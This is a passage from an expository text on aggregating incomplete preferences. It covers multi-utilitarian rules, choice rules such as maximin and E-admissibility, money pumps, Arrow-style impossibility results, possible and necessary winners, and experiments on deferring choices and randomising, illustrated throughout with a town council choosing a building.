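The council prefers the library lottery if it scales first, but can't compare the two options if it mixes first. Ben's preference gives no basis for choosing between these procedures, so the instruction to "count everyone equally from 0 to 1" is no longer complete.

Scaling doesn't give the council a complete ranking either. Danan extends his impossibility theorem to rules that need to satisfy IIA only when everyone except one person is indifferent between all options. When individual preferences are complete, relative utilitarianism meets this weaker condition, because society then follows the one person who has a preference. But if we also require a slightly stronger form of Pareto indifference, no non-trivial rule meets the condition and always gives a complete ranking that satisfies independence.

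### Utilities that are not numbers

The pair (v, w) that stood for Ben's utility in an earlier sum is a simple example of the utilities McCarthy and colleagues allow. Their utilities belong to a partially ordered vector space, a collection of objects that we can add together and multiply by numbers, with an ordering that may leave some objects unranked against each other. Adding the same object to two others, or multiplying both by the same positive number, never changes how the ordering ranks them. The ordinary numbers form one such space, and lists of numbers that we compare place by place, like Ben's pair, form another.

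In their example, a person cares about fame, love and money. Her utility for F units of fame, L of love and M of money is the list

(⅔F + ⅓L, ⅓F + ⅔L, M).

She finds one bundle better than another if at least one of its first two entries is higher and neither is lower. Money matters only when the first two entries are the same in both bundles. One unit of fame gives (⅔, ⅓, 0) and one unit of love gives (⅓, ⅔, 0), so she can't compare them. Two units of fame give (4/3, ⅔, 0), which is better than one unit of love, and two units of love are likewise better than one of fame. No amount of money added to one unit of fame makes it better than one unit of love.

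Her preferences also violate continuity. She prefers any positive chance of fame to any sum of money, but if the chance is zero, she prefers the money. No utility set can represent her preferences, so the theorems of Danan and colleagues don't apply to her.

McCarthy and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences, and society's, are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence. They add four Pareto conditions:

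- P1: Pareto indifference.
- P2: Pareto preference.
- P3: if everyone finds one option at least as good as another and someone strictly prefers it, society strictly prefers it too.
- P4: if one person can't compare x with y, and everyone else finds x at least as good as y, then society does not find y at least as good as x.

P1 means that the individuals' utilities determine society's, and independence makes the relationship linear. For n people, society's utility is L₁f₁ + … + Lₙfₙ, where fᵢ is person i's utility and Lᵢ, which replaces a weight, is a linear map that converts fᵢ into social utility. P2 means that no map turns someone's gain into a social loss, and P3 means that a strict gain for someone becomes a strict social gain.

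P4 requires that any options person i can't compare stay incomparable after the map Lᵢ converts her utility. This rules out a council that uses only v for Ben, whose utility is the pair (v, w), because its map discards w. Under P4, Lᵢfᵢ represents person i's preferences just as well as fᵢ did, so we can treat it as her utility, and society's utility is then an unweighted sum.

The society with weights of ¾ and ¼ fits this form. If we represent person 1 by the pair (¾u₁, ¼u₁) and person 2 by the pair (¼f, ¾g), society's utility is the sum of the two pairs. Each person's weight varied only because we took the functions one at a time. But the sum is no more impartial than Harsanyi's, since the weights are now part of the utilities.

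P4 doesn't give an undecided person a veto, since the council may still follow Ann and prefer the library to the pool. Pareto* also protects indecision, but it applies in different cases. A council that ranks everything as Ann does satisfies Pareto* but violates P4, because Ann is indifferent between the theatre and an even chance of the pool or the library, and Ben can't compare them. Suppose instead that two people both weigh fame and love as in the example. In one option, the first person gets a unit of fame and the second gets a unit of love, and in the other they swap. If we add their lists, both options come to (1, 1, 0), so society is indifferent. This violates Pareto*, since neither person finds either option at least as good as the other, but P4 doesn't apply because two people are undecided.

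The four conditions also permit a society that can't compare the two options. We get one by using longer lists that pair each way of weighing fame against love for one person with each way for the other, instead of only matching first entries with first entries. Leaving money aside, the totals are then (1, 4/3, ⅔, 1) before the swap and (1, ⅔, 4/3, 1) after it. When we add the short lists, we treat the value of fame relative to love as a single unsettled question with the same answer for both people. If each person's trade-off is her own, the longer lists seem better.

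With infinitely many people, there may be no ordinary total. McCarthy and colleagues describe a case in which society's utility is an average of everyone's utility, with an infinitesimal weight for each person. This average satisfies all four conditions, although any one person's gain raises it only infinitesimally. We can still divide the population into two groups and add their contributions, so a change in one group's utilities adds the same amount to society's utility however the other group is doing. If every lottery gives only finitely many people a chance of existing, we can set the utility of not existing to zero, and society's utility is an ordinary sum again.

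## Choosing when the social ranking is incomplete

The town has to choose a use for its vacant site, even if the council cannot rank the options. Suppose every resident has Ben's utility set and the council adopts it too, as Pareto preference and Pareto* require. The theatre is worth 3 on v and 0 on w, the pool 0 on v and 3 on w, the library 1 on both, and the dump −5 on both.

### Four rules

- Maximality: choose any option that no other available option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every function in the set and better on at least one.
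- E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed: choose any option that is best on at least one function in the set.
- Maximin: find the lowest value that any function gives to each option, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.
- Selection or averaging: pick one function, such as v or the even mixture of v and w, and choose whatever is best on it.

| Rule | Choice among the three buildings | Choice if lotteries are also available |
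|---|---|---|
| Maximality | any of them | theatre, pool or any lottery between them |
| E-admissibility | theatre or pool | theatre, pool or any lottery between them |
| Maximin | library | an even chance of theatre or pool |
| Selecting v | theatre | theatre |
| Averaging v and w | theatre or pool | theatre, pool or any lottery between them |

No building beats the library on every function, because the theatre is worse on w and the pool is worse on v. But the library isn't best on any function. If a mixture gives v a share of t, the theatre's value is 3t and the pool's is 3 − 3t, and one of these is always at least 1.5. Maximin therefore picks the only building that E-admissibility rules out. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) gives an example with the same structure, in which the person has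 one utility function and a set of probabilities. Two bets pay 1 in opposite states, a third pays 0.4 for certain, and each state has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximin picks the third bet, although it isn't best under any of the probabilities.

If the council can toss a coin, maximality and E-admissibility agree, because a coin flip between the theatre and the pool beats the library. Schervish and colleagues credit Peter Walley with the general result that the two rules agree when the set of probabilities is closed and convex and every mixture of the options is available. Evren (2012) proves the corresponding result for sets of utility functions, if every function in the set respects the person's strict preferences.

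Someone who accepts negative dominance will deny that the coin flip beats the library. Separately, Seamus Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, sees no reason why a council that has to choose a building outright should reject the library because of a lottery that isn't on offer.

### The price of maximin

Maximin, the solution Danan and colleagues suggested, respects Pareto preference, because if every function gives one option at least as high a value as another, the first option's lowest value is also at least as high. But maximin can fail to reflect a strict preference. The pool and a lottery with a five-sixths chance of the library and a one-sixth chance of the dump both have a lowest value of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, although every resident prefers the pool. Bradley considers removing all beaten options before applying maximin, which solves this problem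 but not the next one.

Maximin violates independence. It ranks the library above the theatre, by 1 to 0. If we mix each evenly with the pool, the library lottery is worth 0.5 on v and 2 on w, while the theatre lottery is worth 1.5 on both. Maximin then ranks the theatre lottery above the library lottery, by 1.5 to 0.5.

This makes it hard for the council to carry out its plans. Its best plan is to toss a coin and build whatever the coin selects. But if the coin selects the theatre and the council can still reconsider, it will compare the theatre's lowest value of 0 with the library's 1 and build the library. It will do the same if the coin selects the pool. A council that foresees this would pay to have a contractor toss the coin and start digging before the council could reconsider.

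The choice also depends on the zero and unit of each function, which preferences do not determine. If we add 2 to v, the lowest values become 0 for the theatre, 2 for the pool and 1 for the library, so maximin picks the pool. If we add 2 to w instead, it picks the theatre. Doubling v changes the best lottery from an even chance of the theatre or the pool to a one-third chance of the theatre and a two-thirds chance of the pool. Maximin therefore makes sense only if the planner has independent evidence about levels of well-being.

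### The price of a single function

If the council selects one function, it can rank everything and satisfy independence. But selecting v breaks interval-neutrality, because v assigns 3 to the theatre and 0 to the pool even though their intervals are the same. Averaging v and w treats these two buildings alike, but it also breaks interval-neutrality when a set has a third corner, as in the earlier example of the averaging council.

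Averaging depends on units too. If we double v, the average becomes 3 for the theatre and 1.5 for each of the other buildings. Doubling w favours the pool in the same way. Unlike maximin, averaging doesn't depend on where we put the zeros.

Bradley raises a more basic objection, that if a person's evaluations really conflict, there is no reason to expect each option to have a reasonable overall value. This is a good objection when Ben has no ranking, but a much weaker one when he has a hidden ranking and the planner has the probabilities and common scale needed to average over it.

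### The price of leaving the choice open

Maximality and E-admissibility avoid arbitrary choices of scale, but they don't single out an option, and they can permit strange ones. A lottery with an 84 per cent chance of the library and a 16 per cent chance of the dump is worth 0.04 on every function. If the only alternative is the theatre, worth 3 on v and 0 on w, both rules permit the lottery because it is slightly better on w. Maximin requires it. Bradley calls such options "almost dominated" and says that maximality is too permissive to tell us everything about rational choice.

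He also discusses a rule that does exclude the lottery. An option's regret on a function is the amount by which it falls short of the best available option, and the rule chooses the option whose greatest regret on any function is smallest. The greatest regret is 0.04 for the theatre and 2.96 for the lottery. But the rule picks the theatre over the library and the pool over the library in pairwise choices, and picks the library when all three buildings are available.

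E-admissibility has a milder form of this problem. It permits the library when the only alternative is the theatre or the pool, but not when both are available. Bradley counts this against the rule and prefers maximality. However, when the pool is added to the list, the council learns that no way of weighing v against w would make the library best.

A case of Frank Jackson's that Schoenfield discusses shows why the weighing matters. A sick child can have one of three pills. The first will cure her but may well cause a mild headache. One of the others will cure her without side effects and the other will kill her, but we don't know which is which. Clearly we should give her the first pill, though we know that it won't be the best of the three if it causes the headache. If a cure is worth 10, a cure with a headache 9 and death −1,000, the first pill is not best on either hypothesis about the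 other two, but an even mixture of the hypotheses gives it an expected value of 9, against −495 for each of the others. E-admissibility over a convex set therefore permits it. By contrast, if Ben has a hidden ranking, the theatre or the pool will have a higher expected value than the library whatever probabilities the planner assigns to v and w, so E-admissibility seems right to exclude the library.

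*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) applies Levi's approach to two people, George and Tony, who deliberate together. On this account, they should set aside their own confident probability judgements, at least for the sake of argument. It is also far more realistic to credit each of them with a set of permissible utility functions than with a single one.

Levi used maximin to break ties among E-admissible options, and this causes a new inconsistency. When the only options are the theatre and the library, both are E-admissible, and maximin picks the library. If the council can also build a pool with high running costs, worth 0.1 less than the original pool on every function, the library is no longer E-admissible. Maximin then picks the theatre, whose lowest value is 0, over the pool, whose lowest value is −0.1. Adding a pool that the council doesn't build therefore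 switches its choice from the library to the theatre.

Bradley concludes only that we should reject whatever maximality rejects, without treating every remaining option as a good choice. Even this conflicts with Schoenfield's view of opaque sweetening, since all these rules prefer an option that has a higher expected value on every function. A council could put the remaining choice to a vote or leave it to an official's discretion, which the utility set would limit but not replace.

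### Money pumps

Schervish and colleagues show that under maximality, E-admissibility or maximin, an agent with incomplete preferences can't be exploited through bets that add up to a certain loss. Suppose the agent accepts a bet only when betting is admissible and not betting isn't. Each accepted bet then has a positive expected value under every probability distribution in the agent's set. Their total does too, which rules out a certain loss.

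A money pump avoids this result by using trades that the agent neither prefers nor objects to. Suppose the council has approved the theatre. A developer offers to build the pool instead, and the council, which can't compare the two, accepts. The developer then offers to replace the pool with a theatre that has worse seats, worth 2.9 on v and −0.1 on w. The council can't compare this with the pool either, so it accepts again and ends up with a worse theatre than the one it first approved.

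In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson argues from cases like this that rational preferences must be complete. He assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free, and that a combination of preferences is irrational if it would force someone into irrationality in even one possible situation. On the second assumption, it doesn't matter how unlikely the council is to meet such a developer.

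*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay about whether advanced artificial agents must maximise expected utility, replies that nothing forces the council to accept both trades. The council can adopt a policy of never choosing an option it finds strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After trading the good theatre for the pool, it would refuse the bad theatre and keep the pool.

The essay also argues that this policy never requires anyone to act against a preference. It assumes that strict preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. It would turn down A only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. The policy could then make the agent act against a preference only by ruling out B as worse than A and leaving C, when C is worse than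 B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, so the agent would have kept A.

The policy makes choices depend on the past. Two councils with the same functions and the same two offers may choose differently because one once had plans for a better theatre. Gustafsson's arguments rule this out through a principle he calls decision-tree separability, on which the rational choice now depends only on what can still happen. The principle is attractive if preferences are complete, since the best remaining option is then always good enough. But if they are incomplete, following it means ignoring the one fact that would prevent a sure loss, so an opponent of completeness has good reason to reject it. A defender of completeness can instead argue that the council should have avoided the second choice altogether, because it might have chosen badly there, but a council that can rely on its policy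 does not need this precaution.

The reply requires the decision-maker to remember reliably which options it has turned down. A council whose members change at elections would have to keep records of those options, and later councillors would have to respect the records.

*Randomization vs. Selection* shows that someone who systematically randomises between incomparable options can lose money over a series of decisions, and can avoid the losses by deliberately selecting an option. If the council tosses a fair coin over each of the developer's offers, it has a one-in-four chance of ending up with the bad theatre. It avoids that risk if it tosses a coin once, between the theatre and the pool, and sticks to the result.

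### Narrowing the set

A council may not need a rule for incomplete rankings if it can discard some functions first. Suppose Ann keeps her own utilities and both residents have a weight of 1. If the council uses all of Ben's functions, it can't compare the theatre with the library. If it keeps only the mixtures that give v a share between 40 and 60 per cent, the totals run from 2.2 to 2.8 for the theatre and 1.2 to 1.8 for the pool, while the library's total is always 3. All four rules then pick the library, and the council doesn't have to settle on a single function.

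This council satisfies Pareto preference and uses the same weights with every function it keeps. But if it always narrows people's sets in this way, it must violate IIA. Danan and colleagues leave open the problem of finding weaker conditions that would permit such narrowing and still keep the weights separate from the utilities.

Any such conditions would also have to specify which functions lie in the middle of a set. If we double v and again keep the shares between 40 and 60 per cent, the theatre is at least as good as the library on every remaining function, and the council builds the theatre. Ben's preferences are the same in both cases, so the council can't use them to locate the middle.

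## Aggregating incomplete orderings without utilities

The council can avoid arbitrary units by asking only how people rank the available options, without using lotteries or utilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied this problem in 1951. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his rules use only rankings.

### Arrow's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions on a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

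- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of complete individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: society's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Nondictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences society always shares.
- IIA: society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

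If there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options fails only the second condition. Suppose three voters rank the options, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two voters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

Sen showed that the theorem still holds when the rule is given everyone's utilities on vNM-style scales but units cannot be compared between people. As with the kindergarten children, choosing a unit from each person's own preferences means looking at third options, which IIA excludes. The multi-utilitarian rules satisfy their own version of IIA because they use the utility numbers as given.

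### When only society may be undecided

The social ordering condition combines transitivity with completeness, and we can weaken either. In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard kept completeness but required transitivity only of strict preference. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, keeps full transitivity and drops completeness. With Arrow's other conditions except nondictatorship, there must then be exactly one group, the oligarchy, with two powers:

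- If every member strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- If any member strictly prefers x to y, society does not find y at least as good as x.

When two members of the oligarchy have opposite strict preferences, society can't compare the options, whereas in Gibbard's version it is indifferent between them. The difference matters little for choice, because both kinds of oligarchy leave the same options unbeaten if no voter is ever indifferent.

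In the proof, a group is decisive if society shares every strict preference that all its members hold. The whole population is decisive by weak Pareto, so there must be a smallest decisive group. Suppose one of its members prefers x to y, but society finds y at least as good as x. By IIA, we can place another option w anywhere in people's rankings without changing how society ranks x and y. Let the members who prefer x to y put w between the two, let the other members put w below both, and let everyone outside the group put w at the top. All members now prefer x to w, so society does too, and by transitivity society prefers y to w. But only the other members prefer y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. By a standard lemma, if society shares a group's preference on one pair when everyone else has the opposite preference, that group is decisive on every pair. The other members therefore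 form a smaller decisive group, which is a contradiction.

The unanimity ranking is an example in which the oligarchy is the whole population. It ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every voter does. It is transitive because each voter's ranking is, and how it ranks two options depends only on how voters rank those two. With at least two voters, it also has no dictator. Weymark proves that it is the only rule left if we treat all voters alike and strengthen the Pareto condition to require that society prefer x to y whenever everyone finds x at least as good and someone strictly prefers it.

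This ranking has large gaps. Suppose three residents rank three buildings.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | theatre | library | pool |
| Second voter | library | theatre | pool |
| Third voter | library | pool | theatre |

The voters agree only that the library is better than the pool, so society can't compare the theatre with either. A majority would rank all three, with the library first and the pool last. Even if a thousand more voters shared the second voter's ranking, the unanimity ranking would still leave the theatre and the library unranked because of the first voter.

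If three voters instead pick strict rankings of three options at random, the chance that they agree on no pair is 47 per cent. With 20 such voters, the chance that they all agree on any given pair is less than one in 500,000. Real voters agree more often than random ones, but a large electorate is rarely unanimous about anything controversial.

A smaller oligarchy can rank more pairs. If only the second and third voters belong to it, society ranks the library above both other buildings, but the first voter's preferences no longer count. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between spreading power widely and having a nearly complete social ranking. A weighted sum of utilities avoids the trade-off because it can overrule one person when others gain enough. A rule that meets Arrow's conditions can't do this because it has no measure of how much anybody gains.

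### When individuals may be undecided too

Weymark's voters can rank everything. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, allow gaps in individual rankings as well as in society's, and distinguish three kinds of dictator:

- Strong dictator: society's ranking is always identical to hers.
- Dictator: whenever she prefers x to y, so does society.
- Weak dictator: whenever she prefers x to y, society either prefers x too or can't compare them.

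The unanimity ranking still has no dictator, but every voter is a weak dictator. The impossibility theorem of Pini and colleagues covers social rankings in which all the unbeaten options are tied, or all the options that beat nothing are tied. Such rankings can be incomplete in any way among the remaining options. If society's ranking always has this form, and there are at least two voters and at least three options, then unanimity and IIA imply that there is a weak dictator.

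Under the unanimity ranking, everyone is a weak dictator, which sounds less alarming than having a dictator. But this ranking doesn't always have a definite top or bottom. When majority voting produces a cycle among three options, the unanimity ranking leaves all three unranked. Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, show that guaranteeing a definite top or bottom requires a full dictator under a stricter independence condition. This condition says that whether society finds x at least as good as y must depend only on which individuals find x at least as good as y, so a voter who prefers y counts the same in that judgment as one who can't compare the two.

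Their other two conditions are Pareto preference and Pareto* under different names. With at least three options, the rules that satisfy all three conditions and always give a transitive result are exactly the oligarchies in which society finds x at least as good as y when every member does. An undecided member therefore blocks a comparison just as an opposed one does.

To see why, call a group "winning" if society accepts a comparison whenever exactly the members of that group accept it. Endriss and Grandi first prove that the same groups are winning for every pair of options. Now suppose that two groups are winning, and that exactly the first finds x at least as good as y, exactly the second finds y at least as good as z, and exactly the people in both find x at least as good as z. Society accepts the first two comparisons, so by transitivity it accepts the third, and the overlap of the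 two groups is also winning. Repeating this step gives a smallest winning group, which Pareto* prevents from being empty. Majority rule among three voters has no such group. The first and second voters form a majority, as do the second and third, so the second voter would have to be winning alone. But she isn't in the majority formed by the first and third, so the empty group would also have to be winning, which Pareto* rules out.

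Two members of an oligarchy can rank everything in opposite ways, and society then ranks nothing. A rule that must always produce a definite top or bottom can therefore have only one oligarch, whose ranking society copies. Much weaker demands have the same effect. If every voter ranks at least one pair and society must too, there has to be a dictator, because one oligarch might rank only A above B and another only B above C, which would leave society with no ranked pair. Another such demand, used in a 1991 theorem by Doyle and Wellman, is that society must rank every pair that at least one person ranks.

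Majority rule can still give a transitive result if people's preferences are similar enough. In the version that Pini and colleagues use, society prefers x to y if more people prefer x than either prefer y or can't compare the two. Society's preferences can fail to be transitive even without a cycle. Suppose one voter ranks A above B above C, a second ranks only A above B, and a third ranks only B above C. Two of the three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, so society has both preferences, but it doesn't prefer A to C because only one voter does. Transitivity holds if, however we fill the gaps in people's rankings, every three options include one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that none ranks second, or one that none ranks third. It also holds if voters compare so few options that no chain of two preferences can form.

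There is still a weak dictator if we ask only for a set of winners. Suppose an option wins alone whenever it is everyone's only favourite, and winners stay winners as long as nobody moves them down. Then some voter, a weak dictator, always has at least one of her unbeaten options among the winners. For example, if every voter's unbeaten options win, every voter is a weak dictator.

### Filling the gaps

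A council eventually has to choose, so it may want a complete ranking even from incomplete ballots. Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, find that IIA then rules out even dictatorship. Suppose a dictator ranks the theatre above the pool but leaves the library unranked. Society still has to rank the library, and places it between the two. The dictator then reverses her ranking of the theatre and the pool, while everyone else's ballot stays the same. Nobody's view of the library has changed, so by IIA society still ranks the theatre above the library and the library above the pool. This puts the theatre above the pool, against the dictator's wishes. Placing the library elsewhere leads to similar contradictions.

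They conclude that with three or more options, no rule for all incomplete lists satisfies weak Pareto, IIA and information monotonicity. The last requires society to keep ranking x above y when a voter who had not ranked the two adds that she prefers x. Danan's impossibility theorem for utilities likewise implies that a rule can't both compare options pair by pair and fill every gap.

Puppe and Tasnádi also offer a solution for cases where the options lie on a line, such as budgets from low to high, and we can complete each ballot so that the voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on the completed ballots never produces a cycle. The resulting rule treats voters alike and satisfies information monotonicity, but it satisfies IIA only for pairs that every voter has ranked. The result can depend on how we complete the ballots,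 and we can complete a blank ballot with any option as the favourite. So this method has the same weakness as using only v for Ben.

### Possible and necessary winners

We don't have to choose how to complete people's rankings if every completion gives the same winner. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014) studies two concepts that Konczak and Lang introduced in 2005. A possible winner is an option that wins under at least one completion, and a necessary winner is one that wins under all of them. Which options qualify depends on the voting rule.

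Under the Borda count, an option on a complete ballot gets one point for each option ranked below it. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and the highest total wins. (According to An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, the usual way of training AI systems on people's comparisons implicitly applies this rule.)

Suppose the first ballot ranks the theatre first, then the library, then the pool. The second ranks the library first, then the pool, then the theatre. The third ranks the theatre above the pool but doesn't rank the library. The library could go in any of three places on the third ballot.

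| Third ballot, completed | Theatre | Library | Pool | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| theatre, pool, library | 4 | 3 | 2 | theatre |
| theatre, library, pool | 4 | 4 | 1 | theatre and library tie |
| library, theatre, pool | 3 | 5 | 1 | library |

The theatre and the library are possible winners, the pool isn't, and there is no necessary winner. *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2020) extends the two concepts to the k highest-scoring options. If the town has money for two buildings, the gap doesn't matter, because the theatre and the library are in the top two whatever the third voter thinks.

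The first two rows of the table also show that the Borda count violates IIA. Each voter ranks the theatre relative to the library the same way in both rows, yet the theatre wins in one and ties in the other because the pool's position in the rankings has changed.

A planner can use these concepts to decide which questions to ask. If the third voter says the library is better than the theatre, the library wins. If she says the opposite, the theatre wins or ties, so a planner who accepts a shared win can stop. Xia and Conitzer point out that deciding whether the planner can stop asking questions is the problem of finding a necessary winner.

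Computers can't always solve this problem quickly. In the table below, "easy" means that some algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the number of voters and options. "Hard" means NP-complete for possible winners or coNP-complete for necessary winners. Nobody knows of a polynomial-time algorithm for the hard cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

| Voting rule | How it picks a winner | Possible winner | Necessary winner |
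|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | easy | easy |
| Veto | fewest last places | easy | easy |
| Borda | highest total of points | hard | easy |
| Simpson | most votes in its worst head-to-head contest | hard | easy |
| Copeland | most head-to-head wins | hard | hard |
| Single transferable vote | repeatedly drops the option with fewest first places | hard | hard |

Konczak and Lang claimed that finding possible winners and finding necessary winners are both easy for all rules that award points by position. Xia and Conitzer found a subtle mistake in their proofs and showed that the claim is true only for necessary winners. Later work completed the classification, which *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) states as a single theorem. Among the standard rules of this kind, finding possible winners is easy for plurality and veto and hard for all the others.

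The Borda count shows why the two problems differ. To test whether the library is a necessary winner, we take one rival at a time and complete each ballot in the way that most favours that rival over the library. If no rival can overtake the library, it always wins. This test is quick because we can complete each ballot separately. But a possible winner has to beat all its rivals under the same set of completed ballots, and taking points from one rival gives them to another. Testing for a possible winner remains hard even if each ballot leaves at most four pairs unranked. It becomes easy if the number of options is fixed and every vote counts equally, so the hardness results don't apply to a town choosing among four uses for a site.

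### Unknown rankings and real gaps

Xia and Conitzer say a ballot might be partial because there are too many options for the voter to rank or because she is unable to compare some of them. They complete every ballot to a full ranking, which suits the first case better than the second.

If the third voter has a definite view of the library that the planner doesn't know, one of the three completions is correct. The planner can ask her, or estimate the probability of each completion and calculate how likely each building is to win. If the completions are equally likely, the chances of an outright win for the theatre, an outright win for the library, and a tie are one in three each.

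If the third voter really can't compare the library with the other two, none of the completions is correct, and asking more questions won't reveal a correct one. There is still a strong case for choosing a necessary winner, since it wins under every completion. But we can no longer say that a possible winner may turn out to be the option the voters' rankings support.

The Borda count has to give the library some number of points on the third ballot, and the winner depends on the number.

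| How to score the third ballot | Theatre | Library | Pool | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the unranked option last | 4 | 3 | 2 | theatre |
| One point for each option ranked lower | 3 | 3 | 1 | theatre and library tie |
| The same, plus half a point for each incomparable option | 3½ | 4 | 1½ | library |
| Average over the three completions | 3⅔ | 4 | 1⅓ | library |

If the voter has a hidden ranking and the completions are about equally likely, the average is a reasonable estimate of each building's score. Putting the library last is reasonable only if people tend to leave out options they dislike. That would be a poor assumption if she had never seen the plans for the library.

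If she has no hidden ranking, the average doesn't estimate anything. The half-point method treats her ballot as if she had ranked the library between the theatre and the pool, though it looks more neutral. It gives the theatre 1½ points, the library 1 and the pool ½. No scoring method can avoid this kind of distortion. The theatre must score more than the pool, because she prefers it, so the library can't have the same score as both.

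Comparing the buildings pair by pair avoids inventing a position for the library. Under the majority rule of Pini and colleagues, society ranks the theatre above the pool by two votes to one, and the library above the pool by two votes to none, with one voter undecided. The theatre and the library get one vote each, so society can't compare them. These two unbeaten buildings are also the possible winners under the Borda count, but here they are the final result, and the council has to choose between them by some other method. The drawback is that this majority rule may not be transitive with other ballots.

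*Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2011) considers voters who have not yet answered every question and who may also find some options incomparable because they judge them by several criteria. A planner who hasn't asked a voter about a pair of options therefore has to allow for the possibility that the voter can't compare them. The ballot needs a separate way to record that answer, because a blank could also mean that the voter hasn't answered yet.

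## How incomplete preferences show up in choices and annotations

Suppose the town asks 100 residents to choose between the theatre and the pool, accepts no other answer, and gets 50 votes for each. The residents may all be indifferent and pick at random. They may all have Ben's utility set and pick at random because they can't compare the buildings. They may be bored and tick boxes without reading. Or half of them may firmly prefer the theatre and the other half the pool. The council has reason to treat these four cases differently, but it can't tell them apart from the votes, because each can produce the same even split.

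### Tests that separate the explanations

Further questions can narrow down the possibilities.

| Why the votes split | Ask the same people again | Improve the theatre slightly | Offer to postpone for a small fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | about half change their answer | everyone picks the theatre | nobody pays |
| Incomparability | many may change their answer | votes still split | some may pay |
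| Inattention | about half change their answer | votes still split | people pay at random, if at all |
| Firm disagreement | nobody changes | votes still split | nobody pays |

Asking again identifies firm disagreement, and the small improvement identifies indifference, but undecided and inattentive residents can give similar answers on both tests. A question with an obvious answer helps tell them apart, because someone with Ben's utility set always ranks the dump last, while someone who isn't reading will sometimes choose it. No test based on choices between buildings can detect an undecided resident who follows v whenever she can't decide, because she will answer exactly like someone whose only utility function is v.

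Paying to postpone a choice, or to let a coin decide it, is evidence of incomplete preferences only with an extra assumption. Every function in Ben's set values an even chance of the theatre or the pool exactly halfway between the two buildings. He therefore can't compare the coin flip with either building, and his preferences give him no reason to pay for it. Someone applying maximin to the same set would pay, because the coin flip ranks highest under that rule.

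We can also give people a reason to report indifference truthfully. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants may choose several items from a menu. Those who choose every item receive one at random, so they risk getting something worse if they aren't really indifferent. Those who choose only some make a second choice later, and lose money if they pick an item they left out the first time.

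### Postponing and randomising

In an early laboratory test, *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone choices between lotteries and sure sums to a later session, at a small cost. Some did, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion assumes a link between being undecided and wanting to keep one's options open. Someone with a complete ranking might also pay to wait if she expected to learn before the second session whether she would need the money.

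In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) forced one group to choose between real goods and let another group defer for a small fee. The choices the second group made were generally more consistent. We would expect this if people defer the choices they find hardest, whether because they can't compare the goods or because they are likely to make a mistake.

In Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, students at Maastricht University made 21 choices between two urns and could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour. The share of red balls in the first urn fell from 100 per cent to zero in steps of five percentage points. The second urn always held the same unknown mixture of red and black. Students could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them. Because only the first urn changed, and did so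 steadily, someone with a complete ranking should be truly indifferent at most once.

Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48 per cent ticked this option at least twice, usually in consecutive rows. Cettolin and Riedl excluded another 20 who had made a plainly bad choice in the first or last row, but found similar results with everyone included. In a second experiment, a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, and only 10 per cent of 40 students used the option more than once. Carelessness about close choices alone would not explain this difference, because it should have affected both experiments about equally. In a third experiment, the unknown urn's prize rose to €20, and students used the option at higher known chances of winning, as a model of incomplete preferences predicts.

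The hesitation in these experiments seems to come from unknown probabilities, so the results are better evidence for sets of beliefs, like those of the French and British governments in the climate example, than for utility sets. Some students may also simply have liked the coin flip. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a further task to separate incomplete preferences from a preference for randomising. Among participants who had shown the original pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they preferred to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the original pattern, so perhaps a quarter of the total gave evidence specifically of incompleteness.

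In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) found far more randomising, even when the probabilities were known. They recruited 165 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, and analysed the choices of 148. In one task, each row offered a sure sum or an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the sure sum rose from row to row. Students chose a whole number from 0 to 10 in each row, which set their chances of getting each option. A student who maximises expected utility has no reason to choose anything except 0 or 10, apart from at most one row where they are indifferent. But about three-quarters of the students randomised over a range of rows in at least two of three such tasks, and only 21 per cent never did. On average, they chose to randomise when the sure sum was between $5.30 and $11.90.

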